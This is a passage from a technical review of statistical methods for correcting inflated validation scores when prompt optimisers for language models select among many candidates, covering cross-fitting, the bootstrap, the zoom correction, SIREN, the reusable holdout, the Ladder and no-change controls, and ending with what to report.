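A developer with few graded tasks may not want to keep 300 of them out of the search. They can instead split the validation set, choose a version on one half and report its score on the other. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two scores. The developer may choose a different version each time, and the average is then not an estimate of either version's score.

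*Valuing Winners* compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. When the treatments were equally good or moderately different, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen treatment's true value. When one was clearly better, the uncorrected score did best. Luck then has little effect on which treatment is chosen, so there is little bias to remove and a correction mainly adds noise.

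The paper counts a difference of 0.8 standard deviations as clear. For a prompt that solves 70% of its tasks, the standard deviation of a single result is 46 percentage points, so a clear difference would be about 37 points. Two late revisions of a prompt will differ by far less than that. With more tasks, a smaller difference would be clear.

Splitting also weakens the choice, because it uses only half of the evidence. If two candidates differ by $\Delta$ and the measured difference has a standard error of $e$, the expected regret is

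$$\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{e}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a value. Suppose two prompts differ by 3 points and the variance is 0.1 per task. Choosing on 100 tasks gives an expected regret of 0.5 points, and choosing on 50 gives 0.75. This is a small loss if it removes several points of inflation from the report, but it is a real loss in accuracy, while the inflation only affects what the developer believes.

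The bootstrap avoids this loss because the developer chooses a version using all the tasks. The developer then draws many new samples from those tasks with replacement. For each sample, the program picks the highest-scoring version and records how far its score on the sample exceeds its score on the original tasks. The average excess estimates the inflation, and the developer subtracts it from the chosen version's original score. The standard bootstrap is unreliable when the leading candidates are nearly tied, which is also when the inflation is largest. In the simulations, the results of modified forms depended considerably on their settings.

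A correction can also add so much noise to the estimate that a developer may be unable to tell whether the new version beats the current one, and may keep the current one even if it is worse.

### An interval for the winner

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents the zoom correction, which gives a confidence interval for the selected variant's true accuracy without setting any tasks aside or changing which variant is selected.

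If 50 candidates each solve about 70% of tasks and are scored on 300 tasks, an ordinary 95% interval for one candidate is its score plus or minus 5.2 points. Intervals that hold for all 50 at once, and therefore for the winner, need a margin of 8.7 points if the developer divides the 5% error rate equally among the candidates. That margin is wider than necessary when most of the candidates had no chance of winning.

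The zoom correction narrows the margin by treating candidates differently according to how far behind they are. To decide whether a value $t$ belongs in the winner's interval, the program supposes that $t$ is the winner's true accuracy. It then gives each other candidate $j$, with score $\hat{f}_j$, the margin

$$\max\left(r,\ \frac{t-\hat{f}_j}{3}\right).$$

The winner's margin, $r$, is the smallest number that keeps the chance of any score falling outside its margin at 5% or less. The value $t$ stays in the interval if the winner's score is within $r$ of it. A candidate far behind has a margin so wide that its score will almost never fall outside it, so it adds little to that chance and $r$ can be smaller. The margin $r$ stays at 8.7 points if every rival is close and approaches 5.2 if every rival is far behind.

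In this example, the division by three means that a rival must trail $t$ by at least 16 points before its margin widens. Late revisions of one prompt are often much closer together than that, so the interval would be only slightly narrower than the one for all 50. Correlation between the scores may help more, because a developer who can model the errors that revisions share gets a smaller $r$.

The guarantee holds however the candidates depend on each other, as long as the list of candidates does not depend on the scores. It does not cover the validation scores of GEPA or SkillOpt, because their lists depend on those scores. It would cover a shortlist that the developer fixes after the search and then scores on fresh tasks.

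### SIREN: scoring a rule instead of a winner

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed a method called SIREN for such a shortlist. It works on a separate pool of tasks after the search has ended:

1. The program splits the pool at random into two halves and scores every shortlisted candidate on the first half.
2. It turns these scores into weights that add up to one, with higher scores getting more weight.
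3. It scores the candidates on the second half and takes their weighted average.
4. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results.

To measure the uncertainty of its final estimate, SIREN calculates how much each task contributed to it. Tasks in the first half contribute through the weights, and tasks in the second half contribute directly. SIREN then multiplies the contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and measures how much the total varies, without having to run the search again.

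The resulting figure is the expected accuracy of a developer who picks a candidate from the shortlist at random, using those weights. It is not the accuracy of the best candidate. The weight of candidate $k$, with score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

and the main experiments set $\tau = 1$. At this setting, the weights are almost equal. Three prompts that score 80%, 74% and 60% get weights of 36%, 34% and 30%, so SIREN's estimate would be 72%. A developer who deployed the first prompt would get 80%.

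A smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the top-scoring candidate, but the method's guarantee requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on picking the best candidate contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for smooth weights. The guarantee also assumes a large pool of independent tasks and a shortlist that does not depend on them.

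Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 models and two prompt search methods. For each combination of subject and search method, the best prompt's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the accuracy of SIREN's weighted rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gap is real, because the best prompt should beat an almost equal mix of the shortlist.

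Another of their baselines is a better estimate of the winner's curse. They pick the single best prompt on one half of the pool, score it on the other half, and average over repeated splits. The winner's score on the whole pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations. The difference still includes a little regret, because they choose the baseline prompt using fewer tasks.

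Whether a search appears to help can depend on which quantity a study reports. Yi-1.5 solved 19.6% of the mathematics questions with the default prompt. After one of the searches, SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests slight harm, but the repeated-split estimate for the best prompt was 21.1%, which suggests a gain. Most prompt optimisers deliver a single prompt, so the repeated-split estimate is more directly relevant to a developer.

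### Limiting what each score reveals

All these methods correct a score after the search. Two older algorithms try to keep scores reliable while the search is reusing the same tasks, by limiting how much each reported score reveals about those tasks.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described the first in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The program compares a candidate's average score on the feedback set with its average on a hidden holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the feedback score, which reveals only that the holdout score is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score plus random noise. The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close". With a threshold of about 4 points, if a candidate scores 84 on the feedback set and 81 on the holdout set, the program would usually return 84. If the holdout score were 70, it would return a number near 70.

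Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer needs new holdout tasks. A prompt proposer has read the feedback tasks, so its candidates may often score much higher on them than on the holdout tasks, which would use up the budget quickly.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the second algorithm, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit many models to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Entrants therefore cannot learn from small changes in the score, which are mostly noise.

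The earlier counting argument gives a rough estimate of how much a Ladder helps. With 50 rounds, 300 validation tasks and a 5% failure probability, the guaranteed margin is 69 points if the proposer sees every exact score. A Ladder reduces it to 34 points with 2-point steps and to 22 points with 10-point steps. But the margin is already 25 points for a loop that reveals only whether it accepted each candidate, and 10-point steps would also hide nearly every improvement after the first few rewrites.

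Hu and Tang cite both algorithms but did not run either. Using the Ladder to decide which variants to accept would make acceptance stricter, and the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

### A control in which nothing has changed

Even on unused tasks, a measured change may come from the evaluation instead of the new version. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked for this by putting an unchanged model through the same evaluation as the trained models. They studied language models that train on their own answers, but the same control works for prompts.

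Xu, Yan and colleagues tested a common measure of whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The measure takes the problems that the original model failed in all of its attempts, here 128 per problem, and counts how many the trained model solves at least once. They evaluated the original model twice and treated the second evaluation as if it came after training. By this measure, the model had learned to solve 7 of 25 competition problems, although it had not changed.

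Each of the seven was a single lucky success. Requiring two successes removed them all, but the corrected measure's apparent false-positive rate of zero was also luck. The study's 11 evaluations of the untrained model make 110 ordered pairs, and their average false-positive rate was 5.8%. Estimates from four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to get reliably within 2 points of the full estimate. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled all 11 and tested each problem's success rate against the pooled rate.

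For a prompt, the equivalent control is to run the starting version again and treat the second run as the final version. Any tasks rescued or broken in that comparison are noise. In Hu and Tang's records, the same starting instruction scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on GSM8K in different runs, and up to 9.8% of individual results changed between two runs. The model always picked its most probable next token, so the variation did not come from random sampling. Xu and colleagues traced most of a similar effect to the server handling many requests at once. When they sent requests one at a time, the number of changed results fell from 16 in 200 to 4.

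A study with several searches can run this control with little extra compute by scoring the starting version on the test tasks once per search. These repeated scores measure noise in the evaluation but not the winner's curse. To include the effect of selection, the study has to pick the best of several identical candidates, as Zhou and colleagues did in their simulation.

### What to report for each test condition

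A same-source test, a robustness evaluation and a transfer evaluation each need their own results, because a gain in one may be a loss in another. For each condition, a report should give:

| Result | What readers need it for |
|---|---|
| Paired gain of the final version over the starting one, with the same computation for both | To judge the improvement without the inflated validation score |
| Uncertainty of that gain | To tell a real gain from noise, and a precise zero from a test that was too small |
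| Results from several searches with different random seeds | To separate a good optimiser from one lucky run |
| Number of candidates the search tried, including rejected ones | To estimate how much selection inflated the validation score |
| Held-out scores of some rejected candidates | To check the choice itself |

A developer who will deploy one particular prompt mainly needs to know how much its measured score depends on which tasks were sampled. A paper that recommends an optimiser also needs to report how much results vary between searches, since the next user will run a new search. In Hu and Tang's loops with the 1.5B model on TREC, the standard deviation of held-out gains between searches was about 8 points when the validation set had 16 tasks, and about 2 points when it had 256. Testing the prompt from a single search on thousands of tasks would not reveal this variation.

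Scoring every rejected candidate can take a lot of compute, but scoring a sample is enough to learn something about the choice. For GEPA, Hu and Tang scored the starting and returned programs, the five others with the best validation scores, and five more drawn at random. Comparing the returned program with the five high scorers helps to show whether the optimiser passed over a better one, and comparing it with the random five shows whether it beats an arbitrary choice. Researchers should choose the sample before looking at any held-out scores and test the same candidates under every condition.
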